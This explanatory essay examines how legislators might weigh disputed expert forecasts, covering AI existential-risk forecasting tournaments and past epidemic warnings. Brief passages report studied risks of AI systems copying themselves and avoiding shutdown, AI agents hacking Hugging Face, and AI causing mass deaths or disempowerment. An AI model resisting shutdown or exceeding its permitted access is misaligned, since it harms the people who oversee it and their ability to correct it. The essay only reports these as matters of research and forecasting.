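From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 169 superforecasters and domain experts the same questions about AI, pandemics, nuclear war and other threats. Over four stages, participants made their own forecasts, discussed them in teams, wrote down the main arguments on each side and revised their numbers. They could win money for accuracy and for explanations that improved other people's forecasts.

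The institute couldn't wait until 2100 to pay the winners. For dates after 2030, it rewarded participants for predicting what the other experts and superforecasters would answer, a method called reciprocal scoring. Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, gives these medians:

| Outcome | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI kills over 10% of people within five years | Superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
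| | AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| AI leaves fewer than 5,000 people alive | Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| | AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

The experts and superforecasters disagreed most, in relative terms, about the near future. The experts' estimate of the probability of extinction was 200 times the superforecasters' for 2030, about 37 times for 2050 and 8 times for 2100.

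A survey after the tournament suggests that part of the dispute was over whether AGI would arrive this century. Respondents' median estimates of the chance of extinction by 2100 had been 2% for experts and 0.225% for superforecasters. When they assumed that AGI would exist by 2070, these rose to 6% and 1%. For extinction by 2200 on the same assumption, the medians were 7% and 3%, so the experts' figure was only a little over twice the superforecasters'. But the gap had grown from about 2 percentage points to 4, and that gap matters more than the ratio to a legislator comparing a law's costs with its benefits.

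Both groups also gave AI the largest share when the institute asked how to divide an additional $10,000 among efforts to prevent existential risks. The superforecasters did this even though they thought nuclear weapons were almost twice as likely as AI to kill a tenth of humanity.

### Why nobody changed their minds

The experts and superforecasters had months to argue with each other and a financial incentive to be persuasive. But few of them changed their minds, even among the most active, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*. If they had updated on each other's evidence as Lewis recommends, their estimates should have moved much closer together.

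Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, suspect that participants looked for evidence that confirmed what they already thought, and did so more freely when no result would embarrass them in their lifetimes. In support, they report that people who were very worried about AI gave extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run, and that these people overestimated how worried everyone else was. The forecasts fit this explanation, but someone who sincerely believed that AI will become dangerous only once it surpasses people would also give ordinary forecasts for 2024 and alarming ones for 2100.

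Participants who commented on the results had more mundane explanations. One recalled waiting over a week for feedback and forgetting his own reasoning in the meantime. Another said written comment threads had never changed his mind much and wished there had been calls. About half of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters, so fewer experts were left to persuade others.

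The sample may also have exaggerated the difference between the groups. About 42% of the experts, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, which treats AI risk as a priority. People who gave high estimates of the risk from AI also tended to give high ones for pandemics and nuclear weapons, which knowledge of AI alone would not obviously explain. Some of the disagreement may come from how dangerous people think the world is in general.

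The superforecasters' higher reciprocal scores, which measure how well they predicted others' answers, are poor evidence about AI. They earned those scores by predicting other superforecasters, whom many of them may have known for years. The scores had seemed to favour the less worried side, since the superforecasters who scored best gave extinction by 2100 a median probability of 0.088% and the five experts who scored best gave it 0.24%.

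### The first results

By mid-2025, the outcomes of 38 of the tournament's 172 questions were known. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that both groups had underestimated AI. The table shows the probability that each had given to what actually happened on three benchmarks (standard tests for AI systems) and at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for secondary school students:

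| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

A legislator can use these numbers to compare how well the two groups predict AI progress. The experts gave each outcome two to four times the probability that the superforecasters did. Multiplying these ratios gives odds of about 65 to 1 in the experts' favour, but this is valid only if the four results were independent. They weren't, because the same improvements in language models probably contributed to all of them. If all four amount to one surprise, the evidence favours the experts by only about 3 to 1.

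The experts' advantage may not come from understanding AI in particular. On green technology, both the experts and the superforecasters expected too much progress, and the experts expected more. The experts forecast that hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $3.50 per kilogram in 2024, and the superforecasters forecast $4.50, but it cost $7.50. The experts also expected machines to remove 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year. The superforecasters expected 0.32 million, and the true figure was 0.01 million. Specialists may expect a lot from whatever technology they study, which would explain why the experts were more accurate about AI but less accurate about green technology.

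Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Both did much better than a sample of educated members of the public, whose score would have put them at about the 3rd percentile of the participants. But individual participants did no better than simple rules that assumed nothing would change or current trends would continue. Many of the questions were about rare events that didn't happen or things that change slowly, and such rules work well on these. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, which gave weak evidence that the median beat the no-change rule, but not that it beat the trend rule.

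### What short-run accuracy can and can't show

The institute then checked whether the people who had forecast the 38 questions well held particular views about long-run risk. The correlation between short-run accuracy and estimates of each long-run risk was close to zero.

This is a problem for anyone who wants to choose experts by their record. Suppose a legislator averages the estimates of *n* people, and gives person *i*, whose estimate of the risk is *p<sub>i</sub>*, a weight *w<sub>i</sub>* that depends on how accurate they have been. The weights add up to 1. If *p̄* is the ordinary average, a little algebra gives

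Σ *w<sub>i</sub>p<sub>i</sub>* = *p̄* + *n* × Cov(*w*, *p*)

where Cov(*w*, *p*) is the covariance, which measures how far people with high weights tend to give high estimates. When accuracy and estimates are unrelated, the covariance is about zero, and the weighted average equals the ordinary one. She could collect everybody's track record, do all the calculations correctly and still end up with the number she had at the start.

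Even a strong correlation between participants' accuracy and their extinction forecasts wouldn't have shown whom to trust. If the most accurate participants had all put the probability of extinction at 0.1%, the legislator would still have to assume that people who are good at forecasting benchmark scores and hydrogen prices are also good at forecasting whether people lose control of AI. Nobody has tested that assumption, and nobody can test it for extinction.

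The past mistakes of Pinker and Yudkowsky have the same limitation as evidence, because neither has a series of scored forecasts about whether very capable systems obey their developers.

The early results couldn't separate the two camps because their forecasts were too similar. The institute had compared the participants who were most and least worried about AI on 45 shorter-run questions, and found surprisingly high agreement. If two people give an event the same probability, their forecasts score equally well whatever happens.

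A correlation near zero in this sample doesn't prove there's no relationship. With 169 people, a correlation has to reach about 0.15 to be statistically significant. Luck also affects scores on 38 questions, which makes correlations look smaller than they are. If only a quarter of the variation in scores reflected lasting skill, a true correlation of 0.3 between skill and risk estimates would show up as 0.3 × √0.25 = 0.15, about the smallest the study could detect. Few of the questions were about AI, and better data might still show that people who forecast AI well tend to give higher or lower risk estimates than others.

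More of the tournament's questions resolve in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will say by then that AGI exists. The experts gave this a 9% chance and the superforecasters 1%. If he does, the result will favour the experts by 9 to 1, but if he doesn't, it will favour the superforecasters only slightly, by 99 to 91.

### Looking for the source of the disagreement

In 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute tried again with fewer people, who discussed only the risk from AI. It recruited 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, for an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree. The institute reports that over eight weeks the typical sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the typical worried participant spent 31. The sceptics' median estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe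 by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. The worried group's median fell from 25% to 20%, and three of the six members who lowered their estimates said they did so because policymakers and the public had begun to pay attention to AI after the release of GPT-4.

Lack of effort or understanding doesn't seem to explain the gap, because each group could summarise the other's arguments well. The participants then looked for "cruxes", questions that would be answered by 2030 and change their minds the most. One of the best was whether METR or a similar organisation would find that AI systems had dangerous abilities, such as copying themselves and avoiding shutdown. The institute calculated that the answer would, on average, narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5, or by about 5%.

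This is partly a matter of arithmetic. A rational person's estimate now must equal the average estimate she expects to have after learning whether the crux happens. Suppose a worried person puts the risk at 20%, a sceptic puts it at 1%, and both think the crux has a 50% chance of happening. If it happens, they move to 30% and 2%, and otherwise to 10% and 0%. The gap is then either 28 or 10 points, an average of 19, the same as before. The average gap can shrink only if the two sides also disagree about how likely the crux is, and these groups disagreed far less about the near future than about 2100.

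The larger disagreements were about the more distant future. Both groups expected AI to exceed people at nearly all economically relevant thinking by 2100, with the sceptics giving this a median probability of 90% and the worried group 88%. But the worried group expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the world by 2045, and the sceptics by 2450. The sceptics gave a 30% chance that AI would cause extinction, a huge fall in population or very low well-being within the next thousand years, and the worried group gave 40%. Some of the sceptics are therefore not very reassuring. One wrote that policy should be the same whether the chance of 60% of humanity dying was 1% or 25%.

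The institute traces much of the remaining disagreement to more general views about the world. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly. The worried group started from the extinction of many large mammals on most continents after humans arrived, and had more faith in theoretical arguments with several steps. If that's right, a legislator can consider which starting point seems to suit AI better, but forecasting records won't tell her. The sceptics said that demonstrations of dangerous abilities would change their minds more than theory would. Repeating the survey with the same people, now that AI agents have hacked Hugging Face, would show whether such evidence does change their forecasts.

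### The record up to late 2026

More recent forecasts don't clearly favour either side. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compared people who expected human-level AI by 2030 with people who expected it later. The second group did very slightly better, but the difference could easily be chance. Eli Lifland, a co-author of *AI 2027*, put his median date for AGI around 2031, while Ege Erdil, co-founder of the company Mechanize, has argued that it's decades away. People this far apart can still make similar forecasts of next year's benchmark scores, because their disagreement is about what would follow from those scores.

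The AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027*, has graded its own scenario and found that AI progressed more slowly than predicted. If AI progressed at two-thirds of the predicted pace, an event that the scenario placed three years after publication would happen after four and a half years. A slower pace is stronger evidence against the scenario's dates than against its account of the danger.

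Most other forecasters have erred in the opposite direction. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) claims that the best human and AI forecasters have underestimated AI's progress every year. In summer 2026, they gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Problems, famous math problems with million-dollar prizes, by the end of the year. OpenAI claimed to have solved one in September. One such surprise is weak evidence against the forecasters, since events given a 5% chance should happen one time in 20. A long run of surprises in the same direction is stronger evidence, although Alexander notes that some experts deny there's a problem.

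*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* reports that the median date for human-level AI in AI Impacts' surveys moved 13 years earlier between 2022 and 2023, and that prediction markets and models based on computing power have also moved towards earlier dates. A forecaster who uses all the available evidence shouldn't be able to predict which way she will revise her forecast, because if she could, she should revise it now. One large revision after a surprising year is reasonable, but forecasters who keep revising in the same direction are probably reacting too slowly to new evidence.

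The record of forecasts about AI bears on the risk because experts think faster progress is more dangerous. The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel repeatedly surveys experts, superforecasters and the public. In May and June 2026, it asked how likely AI was to kill more than 10% of the world's people within a five-year period by 2100. The median expert said 2% if progress up to 2030 is slow and 10% if it is rapid. Suppose a legislator considers only these two possibilities and gives rapid progress a 20% chance. The overall risk is 0.2 × 10% + 0.8 × 2% = 3.6%. If the forecasters' past underestimates of progress persuade her to raise the chance of rapid progress to 40%, the risk becomes 5.2%. That is a real change, but both results depend on the 2% and 10% estimates, which nobody can check.

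The panel also asked about harms that people may soon be able to observe. The median expert gave a 62% chance that by 2050 an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage. The median superforecaster said 70%, and the public said 35%. So although superforecasters were much less worried than experts about extinction in 2022, they don't dismiss every danger from AI.

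Both groups thought that such an event, if it ever happened, had an even chance of happening by 2035. Multiplying the medians puts the chance of one by 2035 at roughly 31% for the experts and 35% for the superforecasters. If nothing happens by then, the legislator will have learned little. Someone who thought such an event was impossible would have given that outcome 100%, and the experts about 69%, so nine years without one would favour that person over the experts by less than 3 to 2.

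Even observable outcomes can be hard to score. The panel's experts gave a 50% chance that the American, British or EU authorities would restrict the initial release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. On 12 June, just after the survey closed, the American government suspended foreigners' access to two of Anthropic's models. Anthropic had already released them, so the suspension didn't count. Someone who had predicted early restrictions could fairly claim to have understood the politics, but would get no credit for it in the scoring.

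### Forecasts by AI systems

AI systems now make forecasts too. Testing them is harder than testing people, because a language model's training data may include the outcome, such as who won an election, which lets the model answer without forecasting. *A Dynamic Benchmark of AI Forecasting Capabilities* (2024) describes ForecastBench, which avoids this problem by continually adding new questions instead of reusing a fixed set.

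In November 2026, Alexander reported that AI forecasters equalled or beat the best humans on ordinary questions, including those in ForecastBench. The leaders were mostly specialised systems built by start-ups, and he thought general models such as ChatGPT and Claude were about six months behind. A legislator could use such a system to get a forecast in minutes, at little cost, instead of spending weeks and thousands of dollars on a team of superforecasters.

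What she most needs to know, however, is how the risk would change if her bill passed. When the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems about a year earlier, the systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones, and the experts Alexander spoke to thought they still trailed the top superforecasters. Causal questions are harder still. Countries that pass strict AI laws may do so because they already face more danger, so a forecast of high risk "if the law passes" could be accurate even if the law caused none of that risk. Researchers at the institute are studying this problem with *Freeciv*, a computer game in which they can reload a saved position, change one thing and see what happens, which they can't do with a real country.

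AI forecasters have also estimated the risk from AI. Harford describes the Automatic AI Risks Outlook, a project involving Tetlock in which AI systems forecast disasters of different sizes. They put the chance of AI killing about a tenth of humanity at less than 0.5% by 2030 and less than 5% by 2050, and the chance of a disaster that large from any cause at 8.5% by 2050. In the 2022 tournament, the median estimate for an AI catastrophe by 2050 was 0.73% among superforecasters and 5% among experts, so the AI systems' estimate of "less than 5%" hardly helps the legislator choose between the two groups.

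Language models gave a higher figure when asked a different question. In *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026), the psychologist Kauk asked 241 models AI Impacts' question about extinction or permanent disempowerment, five times at each of their settings. The median answer was 10%, and the middle 90% of models fell between 3.5% and 15.8%. The middle 90% of human researchers who had answered the same question fell between 0% and 70%. Newer models agreed with each other more closely than older ones. Models that cost more to use, which tend to be more capable, gave somewhat higher estimates. Letting a model reason for longer barely changed its answer.

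The models may agree because they learned from much of the same text, including published surveys of AI researchers. Of their explanations, 18% mentioned surveys, experts, forecasters or similar sources. Kauk concludes that the answers are unlikely to be independent judgments and may suggest a consensus that doesn't exist among people. In the earlier formula for averaging, the correlation between the models' errors is probably close to 1, so 241 answers are little more informative than one. The narrow range of answers is consistent with this, because an error that all the models share doesn't spread their answers out.

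The more capable models' estimates may reflect information about what AI systems can do, and Kauk suggests testing whether those estimates persist when researchers remove published p(doom) figures from the training data. For now, a good record on elections and economic statistics doesn't show that an AI system's estimate of extinction risk is reliable, and the same is true for superforecasters. If a legislator asks a chatbot for its p(doom) after hearing from AI researchers, the chatbot may just repeat the researchers' estimates.

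## Contested expert warnings about epidemics

A legislator who can't check the accuracy of anyone's forecasts of an AI catastrophe can look at what officials did when experts disagreed about other dangers. Epidemics are good cases to start with, because inquiries have reconstructed in detail what people knew and when. It is fairer to ask whether officials, with the information they had, would have done better to defer to their advisers or to question them than to judge them by outcomes alone. Outcomes don't show who reasoned well, since a sensible precaution can prove unnecessary and a reckless gamble can turn out well.

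### Swine flu in 1976

*The Swine Flu Affair* (Neustadt and Fineberg, 1978) reconstructs the US government's response to a new flu virus from files and interviews. Army recruits at Fort Dix, New Jersey, caught the virus in January 1976, and one of them died. Investigators confirmed 13 cases at the camp, and blood tests suggested that as many as 500 recruits had been infected. They found no spread between people anywhere else in the world. The virus resembled the one that scientists blamed for the 1918 pandemic, which had killed about half a million Americans, and people under 50 had no specific antibodies against it.

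Edwin Kilbourne, one of the country's leading flu researchers, believed that pandemics came every 11 years and thought another was very likely. At a meeting on 10 March of outside advisers to the Center for Disease Control (CDC), most of the others privately put the chance between 2% and 20%, and few expected anything as severe as 1918. They told Neustadt and Fineberg this afterwards. Nobody argued for a number at the meeting, because the advisers saw their estimates as personal judgments rather than science. The risk then sounded larger each time someone passed it on:

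| Date in 1976 | Who described the risk | What they said |
|---|---|---|
| 10 March | Most of the CDC's advisers, privately | 2–20% |
| 13 March | David Sencer, the CDC's director, in a memo | "a strong possibility" |
| 15 March | James Dickson, a health official, to the health secretary | "Unknown" |
| 15 March | David Mathews, the health secretary, to the budget director | The virus "will kill one million Americans in 1976" |

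Mathews reasoned that "unknown" had to mean more than zero. He thought no politician could justify inaction to voters after a pandemic by saying the chance had been only 2% or 5%. He also failed to separate the risk that the virus would spread from the risk that it would be as deadly as in 1918. If each had a 2% chance, the chance of both was 0.04%, or 1 in 2,500.

Sencer asked for a single decision, within two weeks, on both making the vaccine and giving it to the whole population. Manufacturers needed to know soon because they grow the vaccine in eggs, but the government could have decided about the injections later. One adviser, Russell Alexander, had asked at the meeting what evidence would make them stockpile the vaccine instead, and nobody answered him. The CDC's staff had already dismissed stockpiling because the vaccine takes two weeks to work, and they feared that air travellers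 would spread the virus faster than the states could vaccinate people.

On 24 March, President Ford met a group of leading scientists and asked whether anyone objected. Nobody did, though one later regretted keeping quiet. Ford's staff hadn't invited Alexander. The same day, Ford asked Congress for $135 million to vaccinate every American.

By July, months had passed without another case, and most specialists sensed that the odds were falling. But when Ford asked whether anything had changed, his assistant health secretary said that a pandemic was still possible and its probability still unknown. Neustadt and Fineberg point out that "unknown" can't fall. A number could have. Suppose the advisers had said 10% in March, and that a virus on its way to causing a pandemic had a 70% chance of turning up somewhere by July. After months without a case, the probability would have been

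(0.1 × 0.3) / (0.1 × 0.3 + 0.9) ≈ 3%

The pandemic never came. The government vaccinated more than 40 million civilians between October and December, then stopped after doctors noticed cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a form of paralysis, among those vaccinated. The estimated risk was about 1 in 105,000 for the syndrome and 1 in 2 million for death, which implies roughly 380 cases and 20 deaths. The CDC lost much of its reputation for sound judgment.

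Some of the programme's critics were wrong too. In October, three elderly people in Pittsburgh died shortly after their injections. A coroner suggested a bad batch, and nine other states suspended vaccination, but laboratory tests found nothing wrong with the vaccine. A CDC official estimated that 10 to 12 of every 100,000 Americans in their early seventies died on any given day, so some were bound to die soon after an injection by chance.

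Ford did defer to the experts, but the advice that reached him left out how unlikely most of them thought a pandemic was. He could have found this out without knowing any virology, by asking each adviser for a probability and for the evidence that would change it. Neustadt and Fineberg recommend asking for both, though they found that the doctors resented giving probabilities. Neustadt and Fineberg would have made the vaccine but waited for a second outbreak before injecting anyone. Either choice carried risk, and Sencer's fear of delay wasn't foolish. Sceptical officials claimed afterwards that they could have planned and completed vaccination within two months of a second outbreak, but a fast pandemic could have killed many people in that time.

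### BSE, from reassurance to alarm

British officials made nearly the opposite mistake with bovine spongiform encephalopathy (BSE), a fatal brain disease that vets identified in cattle in 1986. Scientists suspected it came from scrapie, a similar disease that sheep had carried for two centuries without apparent harm to the people who ate them. In 1989, a committee under the zoologist Richard Southwood called the risk to humans remote, but added that the implications would be extremely serious if this assessment was wrong.

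Richard Lacey, a microbiologist at Leeds University, was the best-known dissenter. In 1990 he called for the slaughter of infected herds and warned that Britain could lose a generation of people. The same year, vets found a similar disease in a domestic cat, which suggested that BSE could infect species that scrapie didn't.

The government banned the cattle feed that seemed to spread BSE and ordered abattoirs to keep brains and other risky tissue out of human food. But for ten years, according to the official BSE Inquiry, it told the public that beef was safe. On 20 March 1996, the health secretary announced that ten young people had developed variant Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease (vCJD), a new and always fatal brain disease, probably from exposure to BSE.

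Lord Phillips and his two colleagues on the inquiry found that many officials could see the risk but didn't really believe anything would happen. The Independent reported their conclusions that "Uncertainty can justify action" and that advisers shouldn't soften an assessment for fear of alarming people. In a Commons debate on their findings (Hansard, 2001), one MP complained that the official position had left no room for other views.

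In 1989 it was reasonable to think that people were unlikely to catch BSE. The factual error was to replace "unlikely" with "safe" and to keep saying so after a cat fell ill. A minister who deferred to everything Southwood's committee wrote would have repeated its warning as well as its reassurance.

After 1996, researchers tried to work out how many people would die. They didn't know how many had caught the disease or how long it took to develop, and they couldn't work out either from the first few cases. The first ten patients could have been the earliest tenth of 100 eventual cases or the earliest ten-thousandth of 100,000. In 1997, the epidemiologist Simon Cousens and colleagues projected between 75 and 80,000 cases. Azra Ghani and colleagues put the upper limit at 136,000 in 2000, and two years later Neil Ferguson and colleagues gave a range of 50 to 50,000 deaths.

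So far, vCJD has killed 178 people in the UK. *Estimating future variant Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease cases in the UK* (Roberts, Riley and colleagues, 2025) reports that the epidemic peaked in the early 2000s and that doctors have reported no new British cases since 2016. The ranges from 1997 and 2002 both include 178, but also totals hundreds of times higher. Ranges that wide were no use for planning hospital beds, but they could still justify fairly cheap precautions, such as filtering white cells out of donated blood. The health service began doing this before anyone had shown that transfusions could spread vCJD, and doctors later linked three cases to earlier transfusions.

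Researchers went on expecting more cases than appeared. *Uncertainty in the Tail of the Variant Creutzfeldt-Jakob Disease Epidemic* (Garske and Ghani, 2010) projected a later peak of around 11 cases a year, with a 95% range of 1 to 65, partly among people with genotypes in which the disease had been rare. Doctors identified one such patient in 2015, but the projected peak has not followed. *Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease*, a 2017 review, suggests that the disease may not pass easily from cattle to humans. Some doubt remains, because *Estimation of the Exposure of the UK Population* reports abnormal prion protein, the mark of infection, in about 1 in 2,000 appendix samples. In a population of 65 million, that would be over 30,000 people, though nobody knows whether any of them will fall ill.

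Lacey was right that beef could kill people, and he said so before the government did, but he greatly overestimated how many it would kill. Someone who re-examined the official reassurance in 1990 would have had good reason to reject it, but not to adopt Lacey's forecast instead.

### The 2009 flu pandemic

In spring 2009, another swine flu virus spread from Mexico, and on 11 June the World Health Organization (WHO) declared a pandemic. The virus had already reached dozens of countries, so this time it was clear that it could spread. The dispute was about how dangerous it was and whether WHO's advisers were impartial.

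According to Inside Story, two Canadian doctors, Richard Schabas and Neil Rau, complained that WHO had changed its definition of a pandemic shortly before the virus appeared, dropping the requirements that a virus be completely new and cause widespread, severe disease. They blamed rigid planning rather than a conspiracy. Cohen and Carter (2010) reported in the BMJ that scientists who helped WHO plan for a pandemic had done paid work for drug companies that stood to profit from its guidance, and that WHO had never disclosed this work. WHO had also kept the names of its emergency committee secret. In Intellectual Property Watch's *Committee Examines Undue Influence, Coordination In WHO Avian Flu Response* (2010), the committee's chair, John MacKenzie, defended the secrecy as partly a way to stop companies from approaching the members.

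Many governments prepared for a much deadlier swine flu pandemic in 2009 than the one that occurred. Britain's chief medical officer published a worst case of 65,000 deaths, which assumed that 30% of the country's 61 million people would fall ill and 0.35% of those would die. An official review later counted 457 deaths and put the cost of the response at £1.2 billion. France ordered 94 million doses of vaccine and used only a small fraction of them, while Poland refused to buy any. Doctors later linked one of the vaccines, Pandemrix, to narcolepsy in a small number of children and teenagers.

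Calling this a false alarm would be misleading, though. Laboratories confirmed about 18,500 deaths worldwide, but most victims were never tested, and Fatimah Dawood and colleagues (2012) estimated that about 284,000 people died in the first year. That is similar to the toll of a mild year of ordinary flu, but about 80% of the dead were under 65.

A committee under Harvey Fineberg, who had co-written the study of the 1976 programme, examined WHO's conduct. AP (2011) reported that the committee's draft report described WHO's definition of a pandemic as "needlessly complex" and criticised the secrecy and the handling of possible conflicts of interest. But the committee cleared WHO of malfeasance in the draft, according to Intellectual Property Watch's *Committee Nears Final Review Of WHO Performance On H1N1 Pandemic* (2011). The committee's final report, WHO's *Strengthening response to pandemics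 and other public-health emergencies* (2011), also found no evidence that commercial interests had influenced the decisions.

WHO had commissioned the review, which a suspicious reader could object to, but the committee criticised WHO on several points. CIDRAP's *WHO pandemic review wraps up second meeting* reports that the committee also heard from two leading critics, the British MP Paul Flynn and the BMJ's editor, Fiona Godlee. WHO had meanwhile published the names of the 15 emergency committee members and their interests. Medical News Today quotes WHO's view that none of these interests justified excluding anyone. Had WHO published them in June 2009, outsiders could have judged this for themselves while it still mattered.

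The critics were right that WHO handled conflicts of interest badly, but this didn't show that its advice was wrong. Officials could have checked its main claim, that the virus was spreading widely, against laboratory results from many countries. They were mistaken if they treated the word "pandemic" as a measure of severity. A minister who accepted the declaration and then asked how many patients were dying would have had reason by the autumn to order less vaccine. How much to buy as insurance was still a matter of judgment, and Poland's refusal to buy vaccine might look very different if the virus had become deadlier.

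### COVID-19 and the projections of March 2020

In January and February 2020, officials in several Western countries said COVID-19 posed a low risk to their public. Few people there had the virus yet, so this was roughly accurate at the time. But it was a poor guide to the next two months, because doctors already knew that the virus spread between people and had seen it overwhelm hospitals in Wuhan.

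On 16 March, Neil Ferguson's team at Imperial College London published projections for several policies. If nobody acted to slow the virus, the team expected it to infect about 81% of people and kill 0.9% of those infected, causing about 510,000 deaths in Great Britain and 2.2 million in the United States. They called this scenario unlikely. Isolating the sick and protecting the elderly might halve the deaths. Much stricter measures, in force most of the time until a vaccine arrived, might keep British deaths in the tens of thousands or lower.

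The UK locked down a week later and officially counted 75,346 deaths by the end of 2020. The 510,000 was a projection for a different policy, so critics were wrong to treat the lower count as proof that the forecast had failed. The difference doesn't measure how many lives the lockdown saved either, because the projection assumed that nobody would change their behaviour, and many people had begun to stay at home before the law required it.

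Several people who expected far fewer deaths were badly wrong. On 16 March the legal scholar Richard Epstein suggested that about 500 Americans would die, a figure he later raised to 5,000. The next day John Ioannidis, a prominent epidemiologist at Stanford, described a scenario with about 10,000 American deaths. He assumed that 1% of the country's 330 million people would catch the virus and that 0.3% of those would die. The United States passed 10,000 deaths in early April and 340,000 by the end of the year.

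Ioannidis had excellent credentials, so a legislator who chose experts by their standing could have picked him, but she would have done better to examine his assumptions. Although nobody could know the fatality rate precisely in March 2020, a layperson could have asked why a virus to which almost everyone was susceptible would infect only one person in a hundred.

### Masks and airborne spread

In early 2020, health authorities in many countries advised healthy people not to wear masks. In February, the US Surgeon General said in a single message that masks didn't protect the public and that health workers needed them. These claims don't quite contradict each other, because a trained nurse with a well-fitting mask gets more protection than a shopper with a loose one. But he mixed a claim about whether masks work with a judgment about who should get them first. The CDC recommended cloth face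 coverings in April and WHO widened its advice in June, so people who had trusted the original claim had reason to feel misled.

Outsiders such as the sociologist Zeynep Tufekci argued for masks in March. They were right that the evidence didn't support telling people masks were useless, but some later advocates overstated the benefits. In the largest trial, in Bangladesh, Jason Abaluck and colleagues promoted masks in randomly chosen villages. Mask-wearing rose from 13% to 42%, and confirmed infections with symptoms fell by about 9%. That reduction is useful for a cheap measure, but far too small for masks alone to stop an epidemic. The evidence was clearer for surgical masks than for cloth ones.

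The dispute over airborne spread was mostly between specialists. On 28 March 2020, WHO told the public it was a "FACT" that COVID-19 was not airborne. It believed the virus travelled mainly in droplets that soon fall to the ground, so it advised people to keep their distance and wash their hands. In July, Lidia Morawska, an aerosol physicist, and Donald Milton, a physician who studies airborne infection, published an open letter supported by 239 scientists. It asked health authorities to recognise that people could also inhale the virus from the air in a shared room.

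Part of their case rested on simple physics. Health authorities generally called particles airborne only if they were smaller than about 5 micrometres (thousandths of a millimetre). In still air, a droplet of diameter *d* falls at a speed of roughly

*v* = *ρgd*² / (18*η*)

where *ρ* is the density of water, *g* is the acceleration due to gravity and *η* is the viscosity of air. A 5-micrometre droplet takes about half an hour to fall 1.5 metres. One of 20 micrometres falls 16 times as fast and still takes two minutes, long enough for an air current to carry it across a room. So the physicists had good reason to reject the 5-micrometre limit.

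Infection-control specialists replied that each person with measles, a clearly airborne disease, infects about 15 others if nobody is immune, while early COVID-19 patients infected two or three. This gap was a fair reason for doubt, but it couldn't rule out airborne spread, since COVID-19 patients might breathe out less virus. Within days of the letter, WHO accepted that airborne spread was possible in crowded, badly ventilated rooms, and it stated this more clearly in its advice in 2021.

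In July 2020, deferring to experts couldn't settle whether COVID-19 was airborne, because doctors knew more about how patients infect each other and physicists knew more about how particles move. A minister could still tell schools to open their windows without settling the question. Better masks for every hospital worker would have cost far more, so that decision depended more on who was right.

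### How accurate the forecasts were

Recchia, Freeman and Spiegelhalter (2021), in *How well did experts and laypeople forecast the size of the COVID-19 pandemic?*, tested whether expertise helped. In April 2020 they asked 140 British experts and 2,086 members of the public four questions about the pandemic up to the end of the year. They also singled out the quarter of the public who did best on a numeracy test. The table gives the median answers:

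| Question | Best estimate of the truth | Experts | Numerate public | Whole public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK deaths | 75,346 | 30,000 | 25,000 | 20,000 |
| UK infections | 6.4 million | 4 million | 800,000 | 250,000 |
| Deaths per 1,000 infections, UK | 11.8 | 9.5 | 30 | 40 |
| Deaths per 1,000 infections, worldwide | 4.55 | 10 | 30 | 50 |

The experts did better on every question, most clearly on infections and fatality rates. On deaths, their advantage over the numerate public was small, and by one of the two measures of error it wasn't statistically significant. The public's answers were also inconsistent. Their median forecasts of 20,000 deaths and 250,000 infections imply 80 deaths per 1,000 infections, twice the rate they gave when asked directly.

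Both the experts and the public were overconfident. For each answer, participants also gave a range that they thought had a 75% chance of containing the true value. Depending on the question, only 36–57% of the experts' ranges contained it, compared with 10–27% for the numerate public and 8–20% for the public as a whole. A minister would therefore have been right to prefer the experts' forecasts to her own, and to prepare for outcomes well outside the experts' ranges.

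Recchia and colleagues recruited the experts through social media. Only 19 were epidemiologists and one was a virologist, while 65 were statisticians, so they weren't necessarily the people governments consulted. The study's "true" values for everything except deaths also depend on a later Imperial College estimate of the fatality rate. But *Predicting the COVID-19 Pandemic*, a British survey from March 2020, found a similar pattern, in which health workers predicted better than other people and both groups underestimated what was coming.

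Experts have also overestimated epidemics. Recchia and colleagues cite a review which found that only 37% of published forecasts for the 2014 Ebola epidemic came within 50% of the actual number of deaths. Four of the seven "best case" scenarios predicted more deaths than occurred. So a legislator can't correct experts' forecasts of epidemics simply by raising or lowering them all.

Averaging experts' forecasts helped with COVID-19, as it has elsewhere. McAndrew and Reich (2022), in *An expert judgment model to predict early stages of the COVID-19 pandemic*, surveyed infectious disease modellers 13 times between February and May 2020 and averaged their forecasts with equal weight. The average was more consistently accurate than any individual, though it was rarely the best forecast on a particular question. The surveys provided forecasts when few computer models were making public predictions.

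From April 2020, the US COVID-19 Forecast Hub combined weekly forecasts from dozens of research groups. Estee Cramer and colleagues (2022) checked its forecasts of deaths up to October 2021 and found that the combined forecast was the most consistently accurate. A third of the 27 individual models they evaluated failed to beat a simple baseline. Forecasts made 20 weeks ahead had errors three to five times as large as those made one week ahead, even though forecasters got new data every week.

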